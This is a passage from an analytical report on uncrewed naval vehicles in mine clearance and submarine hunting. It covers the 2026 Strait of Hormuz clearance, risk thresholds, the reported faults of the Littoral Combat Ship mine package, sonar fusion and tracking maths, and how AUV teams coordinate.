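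The same remaining mines are more dangerous to some ships than to others. A tanker may have a stronger magnetic signature than a warship designed to avoid setting off mines. Its civilian crew also hasn't agreed to fight. Insurers look at the possible loss. The Jerusalem Post's *Searching Strait of Hormuz for mines could take weeks, delaying shipping return* puts the value of a supertanker and its crude oil at about $300 million. If a mine strike meant a total loss, each percentage point of risk would add about $3 million to the expected cost of a voyage, not counting the crew's lives.

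A navy can accept a risk for its own ships but not on behalf of shipowners. When the US military announced in August 2026 that it had cleared the main shipping lanes through Hormuz, the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO said its members would still make their own risk assessments, as Schuler (2026) reports in *INTERTANKO*.

### Whether to fix a threshold in advance

A navy could set a maximum risk in advance, such as a 2% chance of serious damage per passage. That would give robot teams a rule for when to stop searching. Rosenthal describes clearance as a cycle in which the staff plan and carry out operations until the risk falls to the threshold. A fixed number also makes it harder to lower the standard under pressure, and lets reviewers check afterwards whether a commander kept to it. *A Modern Acceptable Level of Risk Model for the Operational Maritime Commander*, from the US Naval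 War College, argues that stating acceptable risk better would help subordinates understand their limits.

The team can reach the 2% threshold without making the ships safer. If the software treats every pass as independent, a team can always get below the threshold by repeating the same search, even if the remaining mines are buried. A faulty performance model could also keep ships waiting outside an area that is already clear. A limit that suits a routine tanker voyage may be far too strict for a ship bringing food to people who will otherwise starve.

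These are good reasons not to let software open a route automatically when the estimate falls below a fixed number, but weaker reasons to have no threshold at all. A threshold could be set for a particular type of ship, route and set of mine types, and the rule could also require at least two kinds of sensor where mines may be buried. A commander could still accept a higher risk, but would have to record the estimated risk and the reason. At Khawr Abd Allah, that record would have shown how much extra risk the commander was accepting to get the supplies in.

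## Clearing the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

US commanders had to decide how much risk was acceptable on a much larger scale in 2026, after Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas went through the strait before the United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February. US forces searched for the mines partly with uncrewed vehicles, and in late August they declared the main shipping lanes clear. They have released so few details that the operation provides weaker evidence about robot teams than the much smaller CMRE trials do.

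### From April to the August declaration

In March, press reports described small Iranian boats laying mines in the strait. The mines reportedly included the Maham 3, a moored influence mine, and the Maham 7, a bottom influence mine (press reports cited in Trevithick, 2026, *Flurry Of Navy Minesweepers Appear To Be Heading Toward The Middle East*). Unnamed US officials said in April that Iran had lost track of some of its mines.

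On 11 April US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US military operations in the Middle East, announced that it had begun preparing to clear the strait. Two destroyers had sailed through, but neither carried mine-clearing equipment. CENTCOM said underwater drones would join within days, in a statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. warships cross Strait of Hormuz for first time* (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised to share a safe route with shipping companies soon.

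The public learned little more for four months. On 4 May the Navy warned ships about mines in the strait, and a day later the Pentagon promised them safe passage anyway (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines*). On 25 August President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Two days later Cooper made the narrower claim that US forces had cleared the Traffic Separation Scheme, the lanes that ships have long used.

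### Who searched and who placed the charges

The fullest account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times, retold by Stephen in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Uncrewed surface vessels and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, a small team of divers could go out in an inflatable boat, swim to the suspected mine, attach a charge and detonate it. Robotic craft could also destroy mines, but the account doesn't establish whether or how often they did. The teams worked mostly at night.

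In his August video, Cooper credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs (special forces) and aircraft, but did not mention robots. The evidence for the robots' role in the search therefore comes from CENTCOM's April announcement and the newspaper's anonymous sources. The two accounts are broadly consistent, but neither gives the number of vehicles, the hours they searched or the number of mines they found. Using divers also put people back in the minefield, which navies bought robots to avoid.

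There is no public evidence on whether the vehicles worked as a team or independently. The Financial Times account fits either two AUVs running fixed tracks in neighbouring strips or a team that shared out its work. Teamwork is less likely for the whole job. Mark Bock, a retired US Navy captain who works for the sonar maker Thales, told Reuters in April that groups of robots able to search for, identify and destroy mines did not yet exist (Bryan-Low, *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz*).

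Nobody has published who approved each detonation either. In the usual process that Bryan-Low describes, vehicles send or bring their data to crews outside the minefield, who identify the object and decide how to deal with it. A diver attaching a charge by hand can also see the object and stop. This gives closer human control than any radio link, but it doesn't show whether the team's leader or a commander elsewhere gave the order.

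### The mine package on Littoral Combat Ships

The Navy had planned to do this work with other equipment. Until 2025 it kept four wooden-hulled Avenger-class minehunters in Bahrain. It replaced them with three Littoral Combat Ships (LCS), the Canberra, Santa Barbara and Tulsa. These are larger metal warships that carry uncrewed mine-hunting equipment. A heavy-lift ship took the retired Avengers away in January 2026, a month before the war.

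Each LCS carries two USVs, which can tow either an AQS-20 sonar or gear for sweeping influence mines. It also has a helicopter with a laser system for detecting mines and a separate system for destroying them. Military Times' *The US Navy decommissioned Middle East minesweepers last year* (2026) quotes a Navy official as saying that the package works "at a safer distance from minefields" than the Avengers did.

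A Navy briefing from about nine months before the mining gave a much worse picture. Spendley and Johnston, in *Demining Hormuz*, report these problems from it:

- Each USV needed over four hours of maintenance before a mission, then an hour and a half of calibration in the water. A vehicle that did this before every ten-hour search would spend about 35% of its time getting ready.
- On several missions the sonar recorded nothing, and the crew found out only when they analysed the data afterwards.
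- To identify a bottom mine, the towed sonar's camera had to pass directly over it. This failed even in the fairly clear water off southern California, and the Gulf is murkier. The officer giving the briefing wanted the Navy to identify mines by detailed sonar, as other navies do.
- The USVs' radio range was so short that the ship had to operate near the minefield, or inside it, to stay in contact.
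- Several items, including the crane and the lift that move the equipment, had no backup on board. If one broke, the mission stopped.

The recording failure is probably the most dangerous of these if nobody checks the data. A planner could mark a strip as searched when the vehicle had collected nothing there, and the risk map would then be wrong where ships were about to go. The radio problem is also serious because the main argument for the package is that it keeps the ship away from the mines, and a ship that has to follow its robots into the minefield to supervise them gains little distance.

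Spendley and Johnston also report that during an exercise with the Tulsa off San Diego, a runaway USV ended up near Mexican waters and the ship couldn't recover it. They quote the head of the Navy's mine countermeasures technical division on the risk of a vehicle drifting or going off by itself, with the practice minefield only a mile from the maritime border. The quotation describes what might happen and mentions an underwater vehicle, so it supports their account only indirectly. The cause is not public. A USV that loses contact should stop or return, so either that rule failed or something else did, such as the engine or the navigation.

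Their publisher, Hunterbrook Media, has an affiliated investment firm that may trade on its reporting, although the firm had no related positions when the article came out. The Pentagon declined to comment. *U.S. Navy Stages for Mine Clearance as Hormuz Blockade Begins*, in Naval News, also calls the package problem-ridden, but Johnston is its main writer, so it isn't independent confirmation. The criticism is still fairly credible because it came from a Navy officer responsible for mine countermeasures. But one briefing can't show how often the equipment fails. Failure rates from the Pentagon's operational test office would be better evidence than the briefing or the Navy official's praise.

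### Whether these ships took part

There is no public evidence that any of the three ships has hunted mines in the strait. The Navy had moved them out of Bahrain before the war, a sensible precaution against attack. By mid-March the Tulsa and Santa Barbara were in Malaysia, about 3,000 nautical miles away (The Maritime Executive, *As Iran Lays Mines, Two Gulf-Based Minesweepers Were Moved to Malaysia*, 2026). Both then went to Singapore for maintenance.

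The Tulsa sailed west in early April, but the Santa Barbara was still in Singapore when the clearance began. A photograph released by U.S. Central Command (2026) shows the Canberra in the Arabian Sea on 17 April, but it was enforcing the blockade of Iranian ports. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines*, a CENTCOM fact sheet from early April listed no littoral combat ships among the forces that had played a role in the war.

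This evidence mostly covers the first week of a four-month operation. An LCS could have joined later, and the USVs in the Financial Times account could have come from one. Two Avengers based in Japan sailed west in April, and Trump said traditional minesweepers were on their way, but there is no public confirmation that they took part either. The Hormuz operation therefore can't count as a success or a failure for the LCS package.

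### Why an estimate of weeks became months

In April, Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, said that clearing the strait could take two or three weeks. It took about four and a half months, counting from 11 April to Cooper's video on 27 August, which is six to ten times his estimate.

The estimate came from a wargame that Dee (2026) described in *UDT 2026*. It assumed two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres, and sonars that scan a strip 600 metres wide. Covering one minefield takes about 70 passes. The plan called for 280 passes of about ten hours each, enough to cover both fields twice. The suggested force had seven USVs towing sonars and 14 AUVs. If all 21 vehicles searched without stopping, they would finish in under six days. If they spent only a third of their time searching, they would need about 17 days, which fits the estimate of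 a few weeks.

Clark assumed that Iran would not seriously oppose the robots, but Iran still had missiles, drones and explosive boats, and the fighting stopped and restarted. Iran also claims to have seized a US AUV. Working at night can't explain the delay by itself, since 21 vehicles doing one pass a night would finish in two weeks. Two vehicles at the same pace would need 140 nights, very close to the actual time. Nobody has published the size of the real force, so this calculation shows only that a small force could explain the delay without any failure of the technology.

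The clearance may also have been slow because identifying and destroying mines took longer than searching for them, or because the teams spent weeks waiting for safe conditions. But the lanes that Cooper declared clear almost certainly cover much less than the wargame's 8,000 square kilometres, which makes the real pace even slower by comparison. Clark's estimate was reasonable given its assumptions, but a navy planning to reopen a strait during a war shouldn't rely on it.

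### The British and French-led coalition

Britain and France prepared a separate clearance force and planned to deploy it only after the fighting ended. Its main British ship, RFA Lyme Bay, is a support vessel that acts as a mothership for uncrewed minehunting systems and carries more than 100 mine-warfare specialists. It reached the region by 24 June, according to *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East* (Schuler, 2026). According to AFP's *How can France-UK mission help reopen Strait of Hormuz?*, France had two minehunters nearby, Italy offered two more, and Germany promised one.

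One of the systems on Lyme Bay could do the job that US divers did by hand. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) describes the Defender, a small remotely operated vehicle with a video display. An attachment called Viper fixes an explosive charge to the mine, and the team sets it off from a safe distance with a firing system called Tornado. The Royal Navy considers the system particularly useful against moored mines floating just below the surface. A person stays in control of the disposal, but nobody has to be in the water beside the mine.

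The coalition came close to starting in July, when Oman agreed to support work in its waters. Bloomberg's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026) reports that British and French forces were waiting for an order to begin a limited operation there, but new attacks on tankers set the plan back. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had already said that Iran alone was responsible for clearing the mines.

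On 6 October a French rear admiral said that France's minehunting vessels and autonomous systems were "ready to go now". According to Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*, the mission had still not started by 26 October. There have been no public reports since then of the coalition finding or destroying a mine.

British experts also dispute the government's presentation of the force. On 1 December Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told MPs that Britain had no dedicated minehunters in the Gulf and was relying on an experimental autonomous capability. Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters* reports that he called the conversion of a support ship into a mothership a "crisis response". Robots reduce the danger inside a minefield, but the mothership and its crew still have to work within range of Iranian missiles, so better equipment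 would not have been enough to start the mission.

### How many mines, and which waters were clear

Estimates of the number of mines varied more than tenfold.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Number of mines |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sources who spoke to Reuters | About a dozen laid |
| June | International Maritime Organization | About 80 in key shipping lanes |
| August | People familiar with allied assessments | 80 to 150 laid |
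| August | CENTCOM | No figure |

Some of the increase may reflect mines that Iran laid after March. The allied figures come from *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026). The people who gave those figures thought the United States had made progress but hadn't removed every mine. A person familiar with the US position replied that the figures were outdated. The real number might also be much lower, because analysts told the Financial Times that satellite images showed no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims. A Pakistani survey ship made the only confirmed sighting in that account, in May.

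CENTCOM could narrow the dispute by publishing how many mines it removed and how thoroughly it searched. It may have a good reason not to, because if Iran knows roughly how many mines it laid, a US figure would help it work out how many are left. But outsiders can't judge the clearance without that figure.

The claims also covered different waters, with Trump speaking of the strait's international waters and Cooper only of the established lanes. On the day of Cooper's video, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which sends security warnings to merchant ships, said that drifting or uncharted mines could still be in or near those lanes. It kept its mine danger areas in force and said surveys and clearance were continuing, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). Gharibabadi said that only Iran knew where the mines were.

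Shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times that they were confident about the southern part of the strait near Oman, where US forces were directing ships. That is useful evidence about the southern route, but it doesn't confirm that all the established lanes were clear. Cooper said the recognised routes were "free of Iranian sea mines", which is a stronger claim than a search can support. It would have been more accurate, and more useful to shipowners, to say that searchers had removed every mine they found and to give an estimate of the remaining risk.

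By early December, more than 4,000 commercial vessels had gone through the strait under US protection, according to CENTCOM. Iran has repeatedly claimed that tankers hit mines, including three on 3 and 4 December, but *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026) reports that there was no independent confirmation. If none of the 4,000 hit a mine and each passage carried the same risk, that risk was probably below 0.08%. This estimate applies only to the routes the ships used, and those routes could still contain mines set to detonate only after some ships have passed.

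Insurance prices suggest that mines were no longer the main worry for ships on the southern route. In September, cover for a typical supertanker could cost about $10 million, roughly 3% of the estimated $300 million value of a tanker and its oil. That is far more than the passages would justify if mines were the only risk, but the insurance also covers missiles and drones, and projectiles were still hitting ships.

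### Mines laid again

Cleared lanes can be mined again. Binnie reports in *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* that Cooper told Congress in May that US airstrikes had destroyed more than 90% of Iran's stock of over 8,000 mines. That could still have left Iran with several hundred. On 30 August, three days after Cooper's video, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that were loaded with mine-carrying rockets.

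Iran then tried using robots to lay mines. At the end of November, a US aircraft destroyed an Iranian USV before it could lay any, according to CENTCOM's statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*. US forces destroyed a second on 3 December. The next day, CENTCOM said the lanes remained clear, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they controlled the strait, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026).

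Stopping two boats doesn't rule out a third that nobody saw, so the lanes need repeated surveys, a job well suited to robots. The first survey records the rocks and wreckage on the seabed, and software can compare later sonar images with that record. Analysts and divers could then concentrate on new objects, though the comparison would miss drifting mines and any that the first survey failed to detect.

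## Fusion: combining sonar from several vehicles to track a submarine

Unlike a repeated mine survey, a submarine hunt has no record of old contacts to compare against. One AUV usually gets only scattered, uncertain contacts with a moving submarine, so a team has to combine its members' contacts while they are still recent. Fusion combines measurements or estimates from several sensors into one picture. *Cognitive multistatic AUV networks* (Braca, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2014) presents fusion as a way to compensate for the low speed, short endurance and weaker sensors of AUVs, but poor fusion can produce a wrong position estimate with very high confidence.

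### Listening and pinging

A submarine's crew can't tell when someone is listening with passive sonar, but a single array gives only the submarine's direction, not its distance. An error of 7 degrees shifts the estimated position about 600 metres sideways at a range of 5 kilometres. Two arrays in different places give two lines that cross near the submarine. The crossing locates it precisely if the lines meet at right angles, but is nearly useless if they are almost parallel.

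CMRE fused passive bearings in this way during the 2022 exercises off Portugal. In *Passive Multi-Sensor Fusion for Tracking Underwater Targets* (2024), Soldi, Ferri and colleagues report that software combined bearings from two seabed stations and two AUVs in near real time.

Passive sonar has become less effective as submarines have become quieter and navies have moved into noisy coastal waters. In active sonar, a source sends out a pulse of sound, or ping, and a receiver picks up the echo. Even a silent submarine reflects sound. But the ping gives away the source's position, and the seabed and surface also return echoes, especially in shallow water.

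Multistatic sonar keeps the receivers silent and away from the source, so a submarine's crew can locate the source from its ping but not the AUVs that are listening. The separation can also improve detection. Orlando and Ehlers note in *Advances in Multistatic Sonar* that a sonar with source and receiver in one place has little chance of detecting a submarine heading straight towards or away from it, because the hull is roughly a cylinder. A receiver off to the side may get a much stronger echo.

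Sonar fusion is decades old, but companies are still developing new combinations of sensors. At the US Navy's Lanternfish exercise in 2026, Ultra Maritime paired a passive array with a separate active sonobuoy (a floating sonar) to try to detect underwater drones, according to TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines*.

### From an echo to an ellipse

Suppose a source and a receiver are 9 kilometres apart, and an echo arrives 10 seconds after the ping. At 1,500 metres per second, the sound has travelled 15 kilometres from the source to the submarine and then to the receiver. Given that total distance, the submarine's possible positions form an ellipse with the source at one focus and the receiver at the other.

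The long semi-axis is half the total path, or 7.5 kilometres. Each focus is 4.5 kilometres from the centre, so the short semi-axis is √(7.5² − 4.5²) = 6 kilometres. The submarine could be anywhere along the ellipse, which is about 43 kilometres around.

A bearing narrows down the submarine's position on the ellipse. If the echo reaches the receiver at an angle γ from the direction of the source, the submarine's distance from the receiver is 24 ÷ (5 − 3 cos γ) kilometres. At a right angle, the distance is 4.8 kilometres, and a 7-degree error in the bearing would move the estimated position roughly 700 metres along the ellipse.

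A second receiver gives a second ellipse. The two usually cross at two points, and even a rough bearing can show which one is the submarine's position. But an error of a tenth of a second in the echo's arrival time changes the calculated path length by 150 metres, and an error in the AUV's estimate of its own position puts the ellipse in the wrong place. The method also fails when the submarine is directly between source and receiver, because the echo arrives with the much louder direct sound.

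Many AUVs tow a single line of hydrophones, which can't distinguish left from right, so each echo produces two possible positions, one on each side of the array. If the vehicle turns, the true position stays roughly where it was and the false one jumps.

### Turning contacts into a track

A contact is one detection, while a track is a running estimate of an object's position, course and speed. After each ping, the tracking software goes through four steps:

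1. Predict. It moves each existing track forward to the time of the new ping. A submarine at 5 knots covers about 31 metres in 12 seconds. The uncertainty also grows, because the submarine may have turned.
2. Match. It compares new contacts with the predictions. A contact close to one may belong to that track, and a contact far from all of them may start a new one.
3. Update. It combines the prediction with the matching contact, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.
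4. Drop. It deletes tracks that have gone too long without support.

The update is a weighted average of the predicted position and the new contact. Say the prediction puts the submarine 5,000 metres east of the ship, with a typical error of 300 metres, and the contact puts it at 5,400 metres, with a typical error of 400 metres. The weight on the contact is 300² ÷ (300² + 400²) = 0.36, so the new estimate is 5,000 + 0.36 × (5,400 − 5,000) = 5,144 metres. Its typical error is 240 metres, smaller than either of the other two. This calculation is the core of the Kalman filter, the standard method for such tracking.

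Matching sonar detections to the track is harder, because a wrong match pulls the track towards a rock or a whale and the next prediction starts from the wrong place. Some trackers therefore compare several possible matches before choosing one.

For the last step, Brambilla, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Localization and Multitarget Tracking in Agent Networks with the Sum-Product Algorithm*, use software that estimates the probability that each tracked object exists. The software declares a target when that probability is above 75% and deletes the track when it is below 1%. If a receiver detects a target on 70% of pings, as they assume, and false contacts are ignored, a track that starts at 90% falls to 73% after one miss and below 1% after six in a row. With a ping every 30 seconds, a submarine that enters an acoustic shadow zone could disappear from the display in three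 minutes.

### False tracks and the detection threshold

A receiver reports a contact when an echo exceeds the background noise by a set amount, called the threshold. A low threshold catches weak echoes from submarines but lets through many false contacts, or clutter. If several false contacts happen to line up like the path of a moving object, the software creates a false track.

The table compares two thresholds in a hypothetical search. The source pings every 12 seconds, and the receiver checks 960 combinations of distance and bearing after each ping. The software starts a track after four matching contacts in a row, and it looks for each new contact in a patch that covers 2% of the area. A strong echo averages ten times the noise power and a weak one averages twice the noise power, and both vary randomly from ping to ping.

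| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that noise produces a contact in one check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False contacts per ping | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| Average time between false tracks | 4 minutes | 3 weeks |
| Average time to start a track on a strong echo | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average time to start a track on a weak echo | 2 hours | 37 hours |

The high threshold is clearly better against a strong echo, since it removes nearly all the false tracks and delays the real one by only a few minutes. Against a weak echo it is nearly useless, because the submarine will probably have left long before the software starts a track. A navy that tests its system with a loud artificial target may therefore choose a threshold that is much too high for a real submarine.

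Three weeks is also optimistic because real clutter isn't random; a rock outcrop, for example, can return an echo on every ping. In a 2010 trial by CMRE, then called the NATO Undersea Research Centre, an AUV formed 36 to 40 tracks in each of three runs with one stationary target. Simulations of the same runs produced about four. Kemna, Hamilton and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles for littoral surveillance* that their simulated data had less clutter than they could expect at sea.

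Track-before-detect software keeps weak echoes, or even the raw hydrophone data, and searches several pings together for a path that a submarine could plausibly follow, instead of deciding on each ping separately. Orlando and Ehlers tested this on recordings from a 2006 sea trial. Using 11 pings, their program followed a weak artificial target that conventional detectors missed, although its position estimates were rough. The method needs more computing power, which is limited on a small AUV. It can also work with passive sonar. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) describes a test in the Stockholm archipelago with eight hydrophones and a Saab AUV as the target.

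### One fusion centre or several

Under central fusion, every vehicle sends its contacts to one computer, perhaps on a ship. Under distributed fusion, each vehicle keeps its own tracks and exchanges them with the others.

A fusion centre can find submarines that no single vehicle would track, but only if the vehicles send it their individual contacts and not just finished tracks. Suppose a track requires four contacts in a row, and two AUVs each independently detect a submarine on half the pings. Each AUV alone has a 6% chance of getting four contacts in a row. Together they have at least one contact on 75% of pings, which raises the chance of four in a row to 32%.

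The acoustic link limits how much data the vehicles can share. If a vehicle has ten contacts per ping and describes each in 64 bits, it needs 8 seconds to send them over standard JANUS. Two vehicles need 16 seconds, which is longer than the 12 seconds between pings. A 128-bit summary of one track, sent once a minute, takes 1.6 seconds. The link is far too slow for raw sound, since an array like the one in the 2010 trial, with 32 hydrophones recording frequencies up to about 3.5 kilohertz, produces at least 3.5 million bits per second.

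Distributed fusion also keeps working if the centre fails, and a vehicle can respond to its own track without waiting for instructions. Brambilla and colleagues used a central design but expect a distributed one to be more robust. A sensible compromise would be for vehicles to exchange tracks routinely and send individual contacts only when an area looks suspicious but no vehicle has enough evidence on its own.

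### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two vehicles have the same estimate of a submarine's position along one line, each with a variance of 4 square kilometres. Variance is the square of the typical error, which here is 2 kilometres. If the estimates came from independent measurements, combining them would give a variance of 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4) = 2 square kilometres. But if one vehicle copied its estimate from the other, combining them adds no information, and the variance should stay at 4.

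The error compounds each time the vehicles exchange and combine their estimates. A second exchange reduces the calculated variance to 1 square kilometre. After five exchanges it is 0.125, which implies a typical error of 350 metres instead of 2 kilometres, even though the vehicles have taken no new measurements. An operator would see the uncertainty shrink as if the team were closing in on the submarine.

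Double counting can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose vehicle A sends its track to B and C, and B merges it with its own track and sends the result to C. C now has A's evidence twice. Tracks can also share errors without sharing contacts, for example if two vehicles use the same wrong position for the source.

One remedy is to number every contact and list the numbers used in each track, so that vehicles can discard duplicates. This preserves the most information, but the lists take up space in messages and do nothing about shared errors. Another is covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming that they are independent. For two variances V₁ and V₂, it calculates the combined variance V from

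1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With two variances of 4, the answer is 4 for any weight, so copying an estimate no longer adds confidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a similar example.

Covariance intersection can still improve the estimate when vehicles observe the submarine from different directions. If A's variance is 1 east–west and 16 north–south, and B's is the reverse, equal weights give about 1.9 in both directions. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.94, so if they really are independent, covariance intersection gives twice the necessary variance. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, reduce this excess by using any available information about the errors the vehicles share.

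For submarine hunting, the extra caution is usually worth it, because an uncertainty area that is too large wastes search time, but one that is too small can send the whole team to the wrong place. Whichever method a navy uses, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking the claimed uncertainty against the data. If the software predicts that 95% of new contacts will fall inside a region and only 60% do, it is underestimating the uncertainty.

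### What CMRE has measured at sea

The 2010 trial, GLINT10, is one of the few with published tracking figures. One AUV towed a hydrophone array and processed the echoes on board. The source was fixed, and the target was an echo repeater, a device that records a ping and plays it back, roughly 1.5 kilometres away. In three runs with a stationary target and one with a moving target, the track the AUV chose to follow was within 500 metres of the target for 89% to 100% of updates.

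That is a generous standard, since 500 metres is a third of the distance to the target. The repeater also returned each ping at roughly 30 to 100 times the power it received, which made the target easy to pick out because the AUV ranked its tracks partly by signal strength. Kemna and colleagues wrote that this ranking would probably not be good enough against a real target.

The trial was still valuable because it exposed problems the simulations hadn't. In one run, a configuration error cut off data from the array's navigation sensors. In another, the repeater was so loud that it distorted the bearing estimates, and performance improved when the researchers turned it down.

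CMRE later put receivers on more than one vehicle. *Continuous Active Sonars for Littoral Undersea Surveillance* (Munafo, Canepa and LePage, 2019) reports a 2014 trial in which two AUVs processed continuous active sonar in real time. The source transmits almost without a break, so the receivers can update a track more often than with separate pings.

The best published error figures come from a November 2018 trial off Piombino, Italy. A ship towed a sound source, and two AUVs, Groucho and Harpo, received the echoes from the target, the research ship Leonardo. Brambilla and colleagues compared two ways of processing the recorded data. One estimated the AUVs' positions first and then tracked the target. The other estimated the positions of the AUVs and the target together, so that echoes from the target could also correct the AUVs' positions.

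| Position error | Separate estimates | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Target, average | 268 m | 285 m |
| Target, largest | 842 m | 770 m |
| Groucho, average | 117 m | 76 m |
| Harpo, average | 80 m | 74 m |

The joint method located the AUVs more accurately, but its average error for the target was slightly larger. It scored better on a combined measure that also penalised missed and false targets. The errors peaked when the target or the AUVs turned.

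An average error below 300 metres is good for two small vehicles, and a submarine at 5 knots covers that distance in about two minutes. But the target was a surface ship, and the researchers calculated the error using the track that stayed closest to the ship's known path, which an operator hunting a submarine wouldn't be able to identify.

In 2025, an Italian Navy submarine took part in CMRE's COLD25 trial, which made it a more realistic test. CMRE says its programme is developing AI-based signal processing. But in its account of the trial, it doesn't say whether the robots found the submarine, and it gives no detection ranges, position errors or false-alarm rates.

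Navies publish almost no performance data on submarine detection, because an enemy crew could use a published detection range to work out how far away to stay. Outsiders have only figures from echo repeaters and a surface ship, and can't judge from these how well a robot team would track a quiet submarine whose crew was trying to escape.

### Machine learning for submarine detection

A machine-learning classifier added to the low-threshold search in the earlier table could help with the threshold problem. If it removed 90% of the false contacts and kept 95% of the real ones, false tracks would again appear only about every three weeks, but the software would start a track on the weak echo in under two and a half hours instead of 37. The benefit would be much smaller if the classifier mistook the same rock for a submarine on every ping.

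Researchers are applying neural networks to most parts of the process. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) uses them to estimate a target's direction and distance separately, then combines the two. Because underwater recordings are scarce, the paper relies partly on simulated data. This is reasonable, but the 2010 trial showed how much clutter a simulation can leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) suggests that neural networks can help both to prepare sonar data and to estimate the target's motion.

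The US Navy tested AI-based sonar during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26* (Singsit, 2026) describes the system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, as retrainable. The Navy could therefore update it for new seas and submarines, as it does with its mine-recognition software. To judge the system, though, outsiders would need to know how many submarines it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

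### What the operator sees

In the 2010 trial, the AUV sent its tracks by acoustic modem to a display on the command ship. The operator of a submerged team typically sees something similar, a symbol on a map with a course, a speed and some measure of confidence. As with sonar images of mines, the data behind the symbol mostly stays on the vehicle, because even ten seconds of sound from a single direction would take nearly four hours to send over standard JANUS.

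A single confidence figure can conflate three questions: whether anything is there, whether it is a submarine, and where it is. A whale or a wreck can produce a very good track, with a 99% probability that the object exists and a small position error. An operator who reads that 99% as the chance of a submarine would be badly wrong, and the error matters most if a commander is considering an attack.

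The display should show the three figures separately, along with the time since the last contact and the number of vehicles that detected the object independently. The last two could fit in 16 bits, which would take 0.2 seconds to send over JANUS. They would also help an operator notice double counting, because a track that grows more certain without new contacts is suspect.

Software could also send a short description of its evidence. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) notes that modern systems typically attach a confidence score to a detection or label, and proposes using language models to make the result easier to interpret. Its companion paper on passive detection, also called *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), notes that separate models commonly handle detection, direction, distance and tracking. A message such as "steady tone at 50 hertz, bearing changing slowly" is far smaller than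 a recording, and an experienced sonar operator can question it. But the description comes from the same software as the label, so if the software mistakes a fishing boat's engine for a submarine, the description may repeat the mistake.

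## Coordination: moving the team as the submarine moves

A track soon becomes outdated unless the vehicles keep detecting the submarine from useful positions. Coordinating vehicles in a mine survey mostly means dividing the seabed among them, but in a submarine hunt the target moves, and each vehicle's best position depends on where the others are.

The vehicles are also slow. The AUVs that Kemna and colleagues used in 2010 travelled at 2.3 knots for up to seven hours, or about 30 kilometres. A submarine at 5 knots pulls away from a pursuing AUV by 5 kilometres every hour. The AUV can intercept the submarine only if it starts ahead of it, within about 27 degrees of its heading (the angle whose sine is 2.3 ÷ 5), and the submarine can still avoid it by turning. Faster AUVs exist, but higher speed drains their batteries sooner and makes more noise around the hydrophones. A team therefore has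 to get its vehicles into position before the submarine arrives.

### Choosing a heading by expected information

A vehicle can choose its heading by estimating how much each option would improve the track. Its software repeats four steps:

1. List the possible headings and remove any that break a safety limit, such as one that enters a shipping lane, passes too close to another vehicle or leaves too little battery to get home.
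2. For each remaining heading, predict where the vehicle and the submarine will be at the next measurement.
3. Calculate how uncertain the track would be after a measurement from there.
4. Steer the heading with the lowest expected uncertainty, take the measurement and start again.

The third step works before the vehicle has picked up any sound, because the accuracy of a bearing depends mostly on distance and angle, not on the measured value.

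Suppose two receivers, A and B, are each 6 kilometres from a submarine. The team's estimate of the submarine's position has a typical error of 1,000 metres both east–west and north–south. Each receiver can measure a bearing to within about 6 degrees, which locates the submarine to within about 600 metres across the line of sight but doesn't give its distance. A is due south of the submarine, so its bearing improves only the east–west estimate. The table shows what B's bearing adds. Independent measurements combine by adding 1/error², and the overall error is the square root of the sum of the squared east–west and north–south errors.

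| Position of B | East–west error | North–south error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new bearing | 1,000 m | 1,000 m | 1,410 m |
| South, beside A | 390 m | 1,000 m | 1,070 m |
| East of the submarine | 510 m | 510 m | 730 m |

B should go east, but if A were there, B should go south. If each chooses without knowing the other's plan, they may end up side by side.

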